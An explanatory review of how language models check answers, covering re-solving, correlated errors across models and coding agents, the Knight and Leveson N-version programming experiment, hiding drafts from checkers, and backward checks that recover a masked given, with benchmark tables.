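Re-solving can't be the whole explanation, because checkers that never solve anything also accept a larger share of the wrong answers from stronger models. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A more extensive set of tests determined which programs were wrong.

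This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. They measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, while f is the share of wrong programs that pass, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose the tests accept all correct programs. A solver with p = 0.1 and f = 0.02 has a precision of 0.85, while one with p = 0.9 and f = 0.3 has a precision of 0.97. The stronger solver has higher precision because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though each one is 15 times as likely to pass.

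For some checkers, setting a separate acceptance threshold for each solver fixes the problem. A reward model scores each answer and accepts those above a threshold. Iyengar found that, with a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct than from the smaller 8B version. When he set each solver's threshold so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 did so, as expected by chance. The reward models had been giving the larger model higher scores overall, on right and wrong answers alike.

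#### Whether better solvers are better checkers

If models checked answers only by re-solving the problem, their checking accuracy should rise steadily with their solving ability. Zhou and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, however, checking accuracy (the average of the accuracies on correct and wrong answers) levelled off at about 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On easy problems, the best solvers checked much more accurately than models that were only slightly worse at solving.

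The third view therefore describes the middle of the range reasonably well. On hard problems, models that were moderately better at solving were barely better at checking.

A strong checker can still be worth pairing with a weak solver. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points. The smaller model gained more because it made more mistakes and GPT-4o could spot them more easily.

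### Differences between tasks

Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku, 3-SAT and mathematics problems (GSM8K and the AIME competition) than on questions about general knowledge, common sense and science. They suggest that checking an answer to a factual question takes essentially the same knowledge as answering it, as with the German word "Gift".

The paper makes two mistakes about these tasks. It says that verifying a matrix product has no shortcut like those for Sudoku and 3-SAT, but Freivalds' algorithm is one. It also says that 3-SAT requires exponential time to solve. That was a conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026 with algorithms that take 2^o(n) steps.

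Neither correction affects the measurements, and the one about matrices makes them more informative. Matrix multiplication wasn't among the tasks with large gains, even though this easy check exists. The most likely reason is that the models multiplied the matrices again instead of using the easy check.

### Teaching a model to check

One response is to tell the model not to re-solve the problem. In one checking prompt, *AgentV-RL* (2026) tells the model to go through the given solution step by step, substitute proposed roots back into the equation and look for edge cases, without writing a full solution of its own. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) warns that a checker that just writes another fluent solution can overturn a correct answer. It recommends recording whether the checker found a concrete inconsistency and, if not, whether it left the answer unchanged.

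Such instructions may not be enough. In the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, the checker didn't re-solve the problems either, and accuracy still fell when the same model solved and checked them.

Training has had more success. Chen and colleagues took three small Qwen2.5 models and trained two versions of each on the same mathematics problems. They rewarded one version for solving the problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. Then they had all the models judge another model's solutions.

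| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve barely changed the smallest model's checking and worsened the middle-sized model's, so better solving doesn't always lead to better checking. But training to solve improved the largest model's checking almost as much as training to check did.

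The models trained to check also became about as good at solving as those trained to solve. Across six mathematics benchmarks, they averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the models trained to solve. They also wrote shorter solutions, and the 7B model trained to check used about a quarter as many tokens (words or parts of words) per solution as the version trained to solve.

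This is evidence against the strict form of the third view, that a model's solving ability determines its checking ability. The evidence is weaker for problems a model can't solve at all, because Chen and colleagues excluded from training any problem on which all of the model's sampled answers were wrong.

### Recognising facts before recalling them

The clearest cases of models being better at checking answers than at finding them involve facts. *The Future of Facts* describes training eight models on invented facts, for example that the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. After each pass through the training sentences, the researchers asked each model to name the cure and, separately, to judge whether a proposed cure was right.

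In every model family, models could reliably confirm or reject a proposed cure before they could name the cure themselves. With enough repetition, they usually became as good at naming it as at judging it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to name the cure faster than the ability to recognise it.

Recognition was less reliable when a fact changed. After training on sentences with a new cure, the models named the new cure but accepted both the new and the old as correct. The training included no statement that the old cure was now wrong. A model in this state, used as a checker, will approve an outdated answer that it would no longer give.

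The researchers found similar gaps in commercial models from 2026. GPT 5.4 could recall the final score of an NBA game from around 2013 about 50% of the time. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. For heavily reported facts, such as recent stock-market closing prices, recall and recognition were both good, so the gap was small. For winning lottery numbers, even recognition was often poor. Letting the models reason for longer didn't close the gap.

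With p = 0.5, t = 0.8 and f = 0.12, the formula gives a precision of 0.87 for the basketball scores, a gain of 37 percentage points. This assumes that GPT 5.4 rejects its own wrong scores as readily as those the researchers made up. It presumably judges its own wrong scores plausible, so the true gain is probably smaller.

These results differ from the small gains that Lu and colleagues found on factual questions, perhaps partly because of the question format. Benchmarks such as MMLU and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice, so the solver only has to recognise the right answer in a list, which leaves checking with little advantage. Recognition can help more when the solver has to produce a name or a score from memory.

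### Following a chain of deductions

There is also a theoretical argument that checking should be easier than solving for transformers, the networks behind most language models. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) represent a deduction as a route through a graph whose points are statements and whose arrows are valid steps between them. Solving means finding a route from the premises to the conclusion, while checking means confirming that every step of a proposed route is an arrow in the graph.

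A network can check all the steps of a proposed route at the same time, since no check depends on the result of another, and then confirm that every step passed. This puts the task in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of components can solve. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can also check the route in a single pass.

Finding a route is harder because later steps depend on earlier ones. If some statements need several premises at once, the task is as hard as any problem in P. In that case, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve every case in one pass unless TC⁰ and P are the same class. Most experts expect them to differ, but nobody has proved it.

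The argument covers a single pass through the network. A model that writes out its reasoning makes a new pass for each token and can build on what it has already written, so the limit on finding a route doesn't apply to it in the same way. The checker also needs the whole route, which serves as a certificate. If it receives only the solver's conclusion, it has to find a route itself.

Even with a full route, the result shows only that some transformer could do the check, and a trained model may not have learned to. Checking a graph colouring is similar in that each edge can be checked separately, but GPT-4 still rejected nearly all the correct colourings, citing edges that didn't exist.

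## Whether a second solution is independent of the first

Re-solving a problem produces a second answer to compare with the first. If the problem has only one correct answer and the two differ, at least one of them is wrong. If they match, both may be right, or both solvers may have made the same mistake.

### What agreement proves

Suppose two solvers each get 10% of problems wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% of 10%, or 1% of problems.

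Now suppose half of each solver's errors come from a shared misreading, so the wording misleads both on 5% of problems. On the other 95%, each errs independently at a rate of 5/95, or about 5.3%, which keeps each solver's overall error rate at 10%. Both are then wrong on 5% + 95% × (5/95)², or about 5.3% of all problems.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85.3% |
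| Exactly one wrong | 18% | 9.5% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.3% |

With independent errors, the second solution exposes at least 90% of the first solver's mistakes. With the shared misreading, it may expose only 47%.

Agreement also becomes weaker evidence. Independent solvers will often make different mistakes, so at most one in 82 of their matching answers (about 1.2%) is wrong. A shared misreading, such as swapping the prices of pens and notebooks, tends to lead both solvers to the same wrong answer. If it always does, about 5.5% of matching answers are wrong, so a match only roughly halves the original 10% chance of error.

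Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for this. If the solvers' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share of problems both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation is zero for independent errors and about 0.47 in the misreading example. Whatever the correlation, the two solvers are both wrong at most as often as the better solver is wrong.

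Joint errors also rise when some problems are harder than others, even if neither solver misreads anything. Suppose half of the problems are easy and both solvers always get them right, while each gets 20% of the hard ones wrong. Each solver then errs on 10% of all problems. If their errors on the hard problems are independent, both are wrong on 4% of those, or 2% of all problems. That is twice the 1% expected if all problems were equally hard and each solver had the same overall error rate.

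Majority voting extends re-solving to three or more solutions. If three solvers each err independently on 10% of problems, at least two are wrong on 2.8% of problems. If all three share the misreading, this rises to 5.8%. With nine solvers, the chance of a wrong majority falls to at most 0.09% if they are independent, but is still about 5% if they share the misreading.

Agreement among samples is some evidence that an answer is correct. Agrawal and colleagues drew each set of four samples from a single small model and counted each sample as a vote for its answer. On the part of GSM8K they used for development, answers with one vote were correct 10% of the time, those with two votes 51%, and those with three votes 78%. But on the much harder JEEBench, 46% of unanimous answers were wrong.

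### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Engineers have used re-solving in safety-critical software. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the programs and uses the majority result. The Airbus A310 used a two-program form of this method to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if the programs' outputs differed for too long. The method's reliability calculations assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

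Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities. The students worked separately from the same specification, and each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on another million tests and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. A program failed a test if it crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference.

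Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. One shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this from the angle at one of the points, which is 0° if the other two are on the same side of it and 180° if they are on opposite sides. More than one student handled only one of these cases. One of their programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

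Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be difficult for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they add that programs could fail together even when their faults looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. Comparing the faults alone would therefore miss some of the dependence.

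According to the reply, voting still cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for majority votes of three. But the failure counts for the students' individual programs imply that if the programs had failed independently, the rate for majority votes would have been about 0.000001, roughly 40 times lower.

### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a 200-test screen and went on to a million further tests.

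| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | About 126 | 115.36 |
| Average failures, single program | About 700 | 387.44 |
| Average failures, majority of three | About 40 | 130.99 |

The agents' failures clustered in two of the specification's 15 launch conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 4, but the one through all three has a radius of 8.5. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 5. The fault appeared in all three languages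 and in programs from several agent systems.

For two other conditions, the specification left unclear which of two angles to compare with a limit. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it changed some borderline results under the limited-precision comparison the programs had to use.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the errors with angles better than the errors with circles, where the question seems clear and the programs got the geometry wrong. Clearer wording would remove an ambiguity, but it wouldn't necessarily stop solvers from using the same wrong formula.

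Of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs, 11,844 never failed under majority voting. Much of this success has little to do with diversity, because 27 programs never failed on their own and any group with at least two of them is certain to succeed. This accounts for 10,296 groups. Of the remaining 7,000 groups, where voting could have failed, 1,548 (22%) never did.

The fall in average failures also needs careful interpretation, because one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173 instead of 387. Voting in groups of three deals well with one very bad program, because the other two outvote it.

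Voting is less effective against a fault that many programs share. No group of three failed more than 419 times. If 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests and there were no other failures, the average group would fail 130.96 times, almost exactly the measured 130.99. A single cluster of shared failures could therefore explain nearly all the failures that remained after voting.

The bad program also makes the agents look more independent than they were. Its failures account for about 85 of the 115 coincidences expected by chance, so the 429 observed were only 3.7 times the expected number. The students' ratio was about ten, yet voting cut their average failures by a factor of about 17, compared with three for the agents.

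### How much of the possible gain voting achieves

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the benefit of voting more directly. They had 12 models write programs for 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed any of three basic tests, they formed groups of three or five programs for the same problem. For each group, they calculated:

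1. the share of its programs that pass every test
2. the probability that a majority vote would pass every test if the programs failed independently, given how many tests each one fails
3. whether the actual majority vote passes every test

The possible gain is the second figure minus the first. The actual gain is the third figure (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) minus the first. *Redundancy effectiveness* is the total actual gain divided by the total possible gain, with both totals taken over many groups.

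For example, suppose three programs each fail two of 20 tests. None passes every test, so the first figure is 0. If their failures were independent, each would pass a given test with probability 0.9, and at least two of the three would pass it with probability 0.972. The majority would then pass all 20 tests with probability 0.972²⁰, or about 0.57. But if all three programs fail the same two tests, the majority vote fails them too and does no better than a single program.

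Across all groups, effectiveness was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five. Reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. If the programs had failed independently, groups of five would have reached about 0.95.

The independence figure assumes that every test is equally hard, so part of the shortfall may come from tests that are difficult for any program. The rest can come from shared faults, which test results don't always make obvious. On one grid problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault of using overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, when the answer depended on the layout.

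### Which kinds of diversity helped

Nogueira and colleagues also compared groups whose members shared a characteristic with groups whose members differed in it. The table gives redundancy effectiveness for groups of three.

| What varied | Same throughout | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most. With five programs from one model, effectiveness was only 0.24, so adding more solutions from the same model didn't close the gap. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports a similar result for multiple-choice questions, where separate samples from Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually gave the same letter, including on many questions the model got wrong.

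Changing the prompt did little, even though one style asked for unconventional solutions. A new prompt or language doesn't guarantee a new method. On one problem, many programs used a loop where a direct calculation was possible, and they all failed the same large tests because the loop was too slow. The less-work rule forces program checkers to use a different method, but re-solving has no similar rule.

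The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. But no mixture was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone was correct 98% of the time on the programs that passed the basic tests, while the most reliable mixture, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 97%. A second model can still help by flagging disagreements, even if its vote wouldn't improve the final answer.

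#### Errors that different models share

Models from different companies learn from overlapping data, which may explain why they often give the same wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

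Some of these shared errors may be faults in the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models from two companies and found that all four got the same six of 46 science questions wrong. It lists flawed questions as a possible cause, along with shared misconceptions and biases from training.

The evidence conflicts on whether better models are more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The first study measured whether models gave the same wrong answer to a question, while the second measured whether their programs failed the same tests. A strong model might avoid the common programming faults and still choose the most plausible wrong option on a hard question.

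People often seek independence by choosing a model from another family, and this was associated with larger verifier gains in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Gorbett and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. They had 15 models judge the same true or false claims separately, and read the verdicts with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

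Under the formula for joint errors, lower correlation may not help much. If both models err on 20% of claims, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of claims both get wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 15% lowers that share to 6.8%. A more independent second solver can therefore be a worse choice if it is less accurate.

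Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. On three datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models' text answers both accepted were false, depending on the dataset and the threshold for accepting a claim. Contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. The method misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

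### Hiding the first solution

A second solver who reads the first solution may copy its mistakes. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues tested this with Llama 65B in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). The model drafted an answer, wrote questions to check the facts in it, answered them and revised the draft. If the draft listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, one question would be "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"

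In the joint version, the model could see its draft while answering the checking questions. In the two-step version, it saw only the questions. In the factored version, it answered each question separately, without seeing the draft or its other answers. The table shows the share of correct names in the final lists.

| | Easier lists | Harder lists |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 17% | 12% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% |
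| Two-step | 36% | 21% |
| Factored | 32% | 22% |

Hiding the draft raised precision by 3 to 7 percentage points over the joint version. Separating the questions from one another made no consistent difference. The revised lists were also shorter, and on the easier task the average number of correct names fell from 0.59 without checking to 0.38 in both versions that hid the draft.

Newer experiments suggest that the effect depends on the checker. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had models judge Qwen3-8B's answers, shown with and without its reasoning. Their results on 500 factual questions, of which Qwen3-8B got only 23% right, work out to the following acceptance rates.

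| Judge | Wrong answers, reasoning hidden | Wrong answers, reasoning shown | Correct answers, reasoning hidden | Correct answers, reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% | 74% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

Seeing the reasoning made Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B much worse at catching errors. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 catch more errors, but also led it to reject many more correct answers. The share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 49% to 69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fell from 34% to 25% for Qwen3-8B. When DeepSeek-V3.1, a better writer, supplied the answers, every judge, even the strong ones, accepted more of them after seeing its reasoning.

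The judges also reacted to features of the reasoning that didn't affect the answer. When Tu and colleagues added true but irrelevant statements to the start of the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, although the answers were the same.

These judges had to give a verdict without working anything out first, but letting a judge reason at length doesn't necessarily make it independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B judged solutions to school-level mathematics problems with 96% accuracy when limited to ten tokens, but only 85.5% when allowed up to 8,192. With the higher limit, it tended to follow the solver's partly correct steps to the wrong conclusion.

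A checker can avoid this by solving the problem before reading the first solution. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested this approach on ten models that handle images as well as text. Telling the models to answer the question first raised their rejection of wrong answers by 13%, compared with judges who saw the same persuasive explanations without the instruction. Telling them to judge conservatively raised it by 25%. When Agrawal and colleagues created new test problems, they had two models solve each one without ever seeing the proposed answer, and discarded the problem if either model reached a different answer.

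Hiding the earlier work matters for reviews as well as short answers. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. A fresh session that saw only the finished work scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced it. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh session's score to tell them apart. Even in the fresh session, the reviewer was still the same model with the same training.

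## Whether recovering a given from the answer is an independent check

A second solution starts from the same question as the first, so the same misreading can make both wrong. A masked-given check hides a fact given in the question and works backwards from the candidate answer to recover it, so it can expose an error such as calculating 46 − 36 as 12.

But a model that misreads a problem when solving it may also misread it when working backwards from the answer. How much the check adds depends on which fact the check hides, how hard that fact is to recover, and what the checker reads.

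### How the check works

The 2022 method of Weng and colleagues has five steps:

1. The model solves the question five times, which may produce several different answers.
2. For each answer, the model combines the question and the answer into a statement of fact.
3. A program replaces one number in the question with X.
4. The model works out X from the statement and the rest of the question, ten times over.
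5. The program does the same for every other number in the question and counts how often the model recovers the original. The answer with the most matches wins.

In one example, Jackie has 10 apples, Adam has 8, and the question is how many more Jackie has. The model proposes 18 and 2. To check each answer, Jackie's 10 is hidden and becomes the unknown X. If Jackie has 18 more than Adam, X is 8 + 18 = 26, which doesn't match the hidden 10. If she has 2 more, X is 10, which does. The answer 2 got four matches and 18 got one, which must have come from a mistaken attempt.

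For a question with numbers x₁ to xₘ, the score of a candidate answer y is

score(y) = matches for x₁ + matches for x₂ + … + matches for xₘ

where each term counts how many of the ten attempts returned the original number. (The paper prints this formula under the name of its other method, but the text makes clear which is which.) The other method hides nothing and asks the model whether all the statements can be true together, so it also works for questions without numbers. On arithmetic problems, hiding numbers generally worked better, and hiding each number in turn generally beat hiding just one.

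Checking answers by recovering a given from them raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on GSM8K from 60.8% to 65.1%. This comparison favours the check because the 60.8% baseline used only a single solution. A majority vote over several solutions scored 78.0%, and using the check to choose between the two most popular answers raised this only to 78.3%. For a question with four numbers, that choice takes 80 more runs of the model.

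Weng and colleagues also looked at the 601 GSM8K questions for which the five solutions included both the correct answer and a wrong one. The check picked the correct answer 58.9% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the model's single most likely solution and 35.7% for a random choice among the candidates. Larger models benefited more from the check, which makes sense because recovering X is itself a problem the model has to solve.

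#### Combining recovered numbers with votes

Choosing between answers by recovered numbers alone ignores how many solutions voted for each answer. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023) used both the recovered numbers and the votes in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*. In their example, three consecutive odd numbers add up to 69, and the question asks for the smallest. Of 40 solutions, 24 gave 23 and 16 gave the correct answer, 21. Dividing 69 by 3 gives 23, the middle number, which explains the common mistake.

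Jiang and colleagues then hid the 69. Starting from 21, the model calculated 21 + 23 + 25 = 69 in all ten attempts. Starting from 23, it got 23 + 25 + 27 = 75 every time. They combined the two kinds of evidence with the formula

combined score = √(share of votes × share of matches)

The answer 21 scores √(0.4 × 1), or about 0.63. The answer 23 scores almost exactly zero, despite having more votes.

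The table shows their results on GSM8K.

| Model | Single solution | Majority vote | Method of Weng and colleagues | Votes and matches combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 55.8% | 67.9% | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 77.2% | 81.9% | 74.9% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4 | 93.4% | 94.8% | 93.7% | 95.4% |

In this comparison, the older method did worse than a plain majority vote. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to having the model rewrite the question and answer as a statement, which can introduce mistakes. They instead left the question unchanged and added a sentence giving the candidate answer.

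Across six sets of problems, majority voting with GPT-3.5-Turbo failed on 505 questions. On 211 of these, none of the sampled solutions was correct, so no method of choosing among the solutions could have helped. Also using the recovered numbers to choose cut the other 294 failures to 240.

A single match was fairly weak evidence that an answer was correct. The models were about twice as likely to recover a hidden number from a correct answer as from a wrong one, so one match roughly doubled the odds. All of these models are now obsolete, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the reasons a recovery can fail haven't changed.

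### Why direction matters

In the shopping problem, recovering the total is easier than solving for the number of notebooks. If the problem had instead said that five of the 12 items were notebooks and asked for the total, checking the answer would be harder than finding it. Finding the total would take only multiplication and addition, while recovering the number of notebooks from £46 would mean solving 36 + 2n = 46.

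Many school problems give the parts and ask for the total. *Constructing Reverse Thinking* (2026), which trains models to reason backwards from a result, reports that backward reasoning made up only 12% of its best model's work on GSM8K, compared with 30% on MATH-500.

In *Fill in the Blank*, Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023) measured how the direction of reasoning affects models' performance. They blanked out one number in each question, gave models the correct answer, and asked for the missing number. These are the results on GSM8K.

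| Model | Finding the answer | Finding the missing number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.8% | 38.6% |
| PaLM-2 | 60.5% | 15.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.4% | 10.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.0% | 6.8% |

The supplied answer was always correct, so the last column also shows how often a check that hides that number and allows one attempt to recover it would accept a correct answer. With GPT-4 as the checker, 61% of correct answers would have been rejected. Difficulty in recovering the number matters less when the check only ranks candidates, because it lowers the scores of correct and wrong answers alike.

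GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 58.4% on the original questions but only 10.8% when given the answer and asked to find a missing number. Part of this drop came from the unfamiliar form of the question. The score rose to 36.1% when the model first rewrote the question to state the answer as a fact and call the missing number x, and to 48.7% when it also wrote a program that passed the equations to a solver.

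Deb and colleagues also checked proposed values for the blank in the easier direction, by putting each value into the question and asking GPT-3.5-Turbo whether the original answer followed. The model accepted 76% of the correct values and 7% of the wrong ones. The wrong values were two to ten times too large, so they were probably easier to spot than real mistakes.

#### Newer models

The gap on GSM8K has since almost closed for strong models. In *REVERSEMATH*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on 20 open models, including several from 2025. They hid a number in each question, stated the original answer as a fact, and had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite the result as a natural question. Each cell below gives a model's accuracy on the original questions, then on the reversed ones. The AgentCoMa questions mix arithmetic with common sense.

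| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AgentCoMa | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.1% / 41.4% | 29.7% / 31.6% | 15.2% / 14.2% | 1.4% / 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.5% / 91.2% | 68.7% / 73.4% | 48.8% / 46.6% | 36.4% / 31.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.0% / 96.1% | 79.0% / 75.5% | 59.8% / 56.1% | 25.0% / 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 96.6% / 96.5% | 69.0% / 74.2% | 75.0% / 60.5% | 56.8% / 37.5% |
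| Nemotron 32B | 93.2% / 89.0% | 54.4% / 47.8% | 71.3% / 43.8% | 32.5% / 21.1% |

Direction still matters on some harder problems. Nemotron scored 27 points lower in reverse on AgentCoMa, and the DeepSeek model scored 19 points lower on AIME, but several models did better in reverse on MATH-500. Even when a model's average barely changed, it often solved some problems only in their original form and others only in reverse. This is encouraging for the check, because a model can sometimes recover the given correctly on a problem it couldn't solve.

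The reversed questions were a favourable selection, though, because Zhao and colleagues kept one only if Gemini 3 Flash both judged that it had a single solution and found the hidden number. New problems aren't filtered this way before they are checked. There don't seem to be comparable published figures for the strongest models of 2026.

These measurements also used only correct answers, so they don't show how often a newer model recovers the hidden number from a wrong answer. Memorization could make this more common, because a model that has memorized a benchmark question can fill in the hidden number without using the candidate answer, and will then accept any candidate.

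Zhao and colleagues found possible signs of such memories. In one case, a model correctly calculated −1, wrote that a number of feet can't be negative, and changed its result to 20, the answer to the original question. On reversed GSM8K questions, models gave the original answer 1.4% of the time, rising to 5.7% when the researchers skipped the rewriting and only added a question about the hidden number. Jiang and colleagues worded their questions in a similar way.

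### When a match shows that the answer is right

As before, R(x, y) holds when y is a correct answer to a problem with givens x. Suppose a checker hides one given, xᵢ, and let V be the set of values of xᵢ that make y correct when the other givens stay the same. Then y is correct exactly when the original xᵢ is in V. A checker that computed all of V correctly would therefore always judge y correctly, whichever given it hid.

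In practice, the checker calculates a single value and compares it with xᵢ. Even with faultless arithmetic, this is reliable only if:

- the calculation takes account of every condition in R, so that the value really belongs to V
- V contains at most one value, so that a correct answer can't lead to a different one
- the checker's version of R is what the problem means

The check can fail in four ways when one of these doesn't hold.

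#### Testing only one given

Two notebooks and 12 pens also cost £46, so a checker that hides only the total will accept this answer. Hiding the number of items exposes the mistake, because 2 + 12 = 14, which is not the number given.

Hiding every number in turn still misses conditions that don't involve a number, such as the need to buy whole notebooks and pens. If the bill were £47, the answer "5.5 notebooks and 6.5 pens" would pass every test, because the items add up to 12, the cost adds up to £47, and both prices come out right.

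Zou, Zhao and colleagues point out in *BiVerify* (2026) that checking an answer against the givens can't show that it is complete. If a problem asks for every number whose square is 9, the answer 3 passes, although −3 is missing.

#### Givens that the answer doesn't determine

If 26 pupils travel in vans that hold eight, they need four vans. A check that hides the 26 and tries to recover it from the answer has eight possible solutions, because any number of pupils from 25 to 32 needs four vans. A model might multiply 4 by 8, get 32, and reject the correct answer. Hiding the size of the vans has the same problem, since the pupils would also need four vans if each held seven.

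This can happen whenever solving a problem involves rounding up, taking the larger of two numbers, or otherwise losing information. Ordinary recomputation handles the case easily because it doesn't hide the 26. Four vans hold 32 pupils, which is enough, and three hold 24, which isn't. The other method of Weng and colleagues, which checks whether all the statements can be true together, also avoids guessing a hidden number.

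#### Irrelevant givens

Weng and colleagues give the example of Dana, who earns $13 an hour and works nine hours on Friday, ten on Saturday and three on Sunday. The question is how much Dana earns at the weekend. The answer is 13 hours × $13 = $169, and the Friday hours have no effect on it. Someone who counts Friday as part of the weekend gets 22 hours × $13 = $286.

The table shows what a checker recovers from each answer, depending on whether it makes the same mistake.

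| Hidden number | $169, Friday left out | $286, Friday left out | $169, Friday counted | $286, Friday counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours on Friday | Can't tell | Can't tell | 0 | 9 |
| 10 hours on Saturday | 10 | 19 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 hours on Sunday | 3 | 12 | −6 | 3 |
| $13 an hour | 13 | 22 | 7.68 | 13 |

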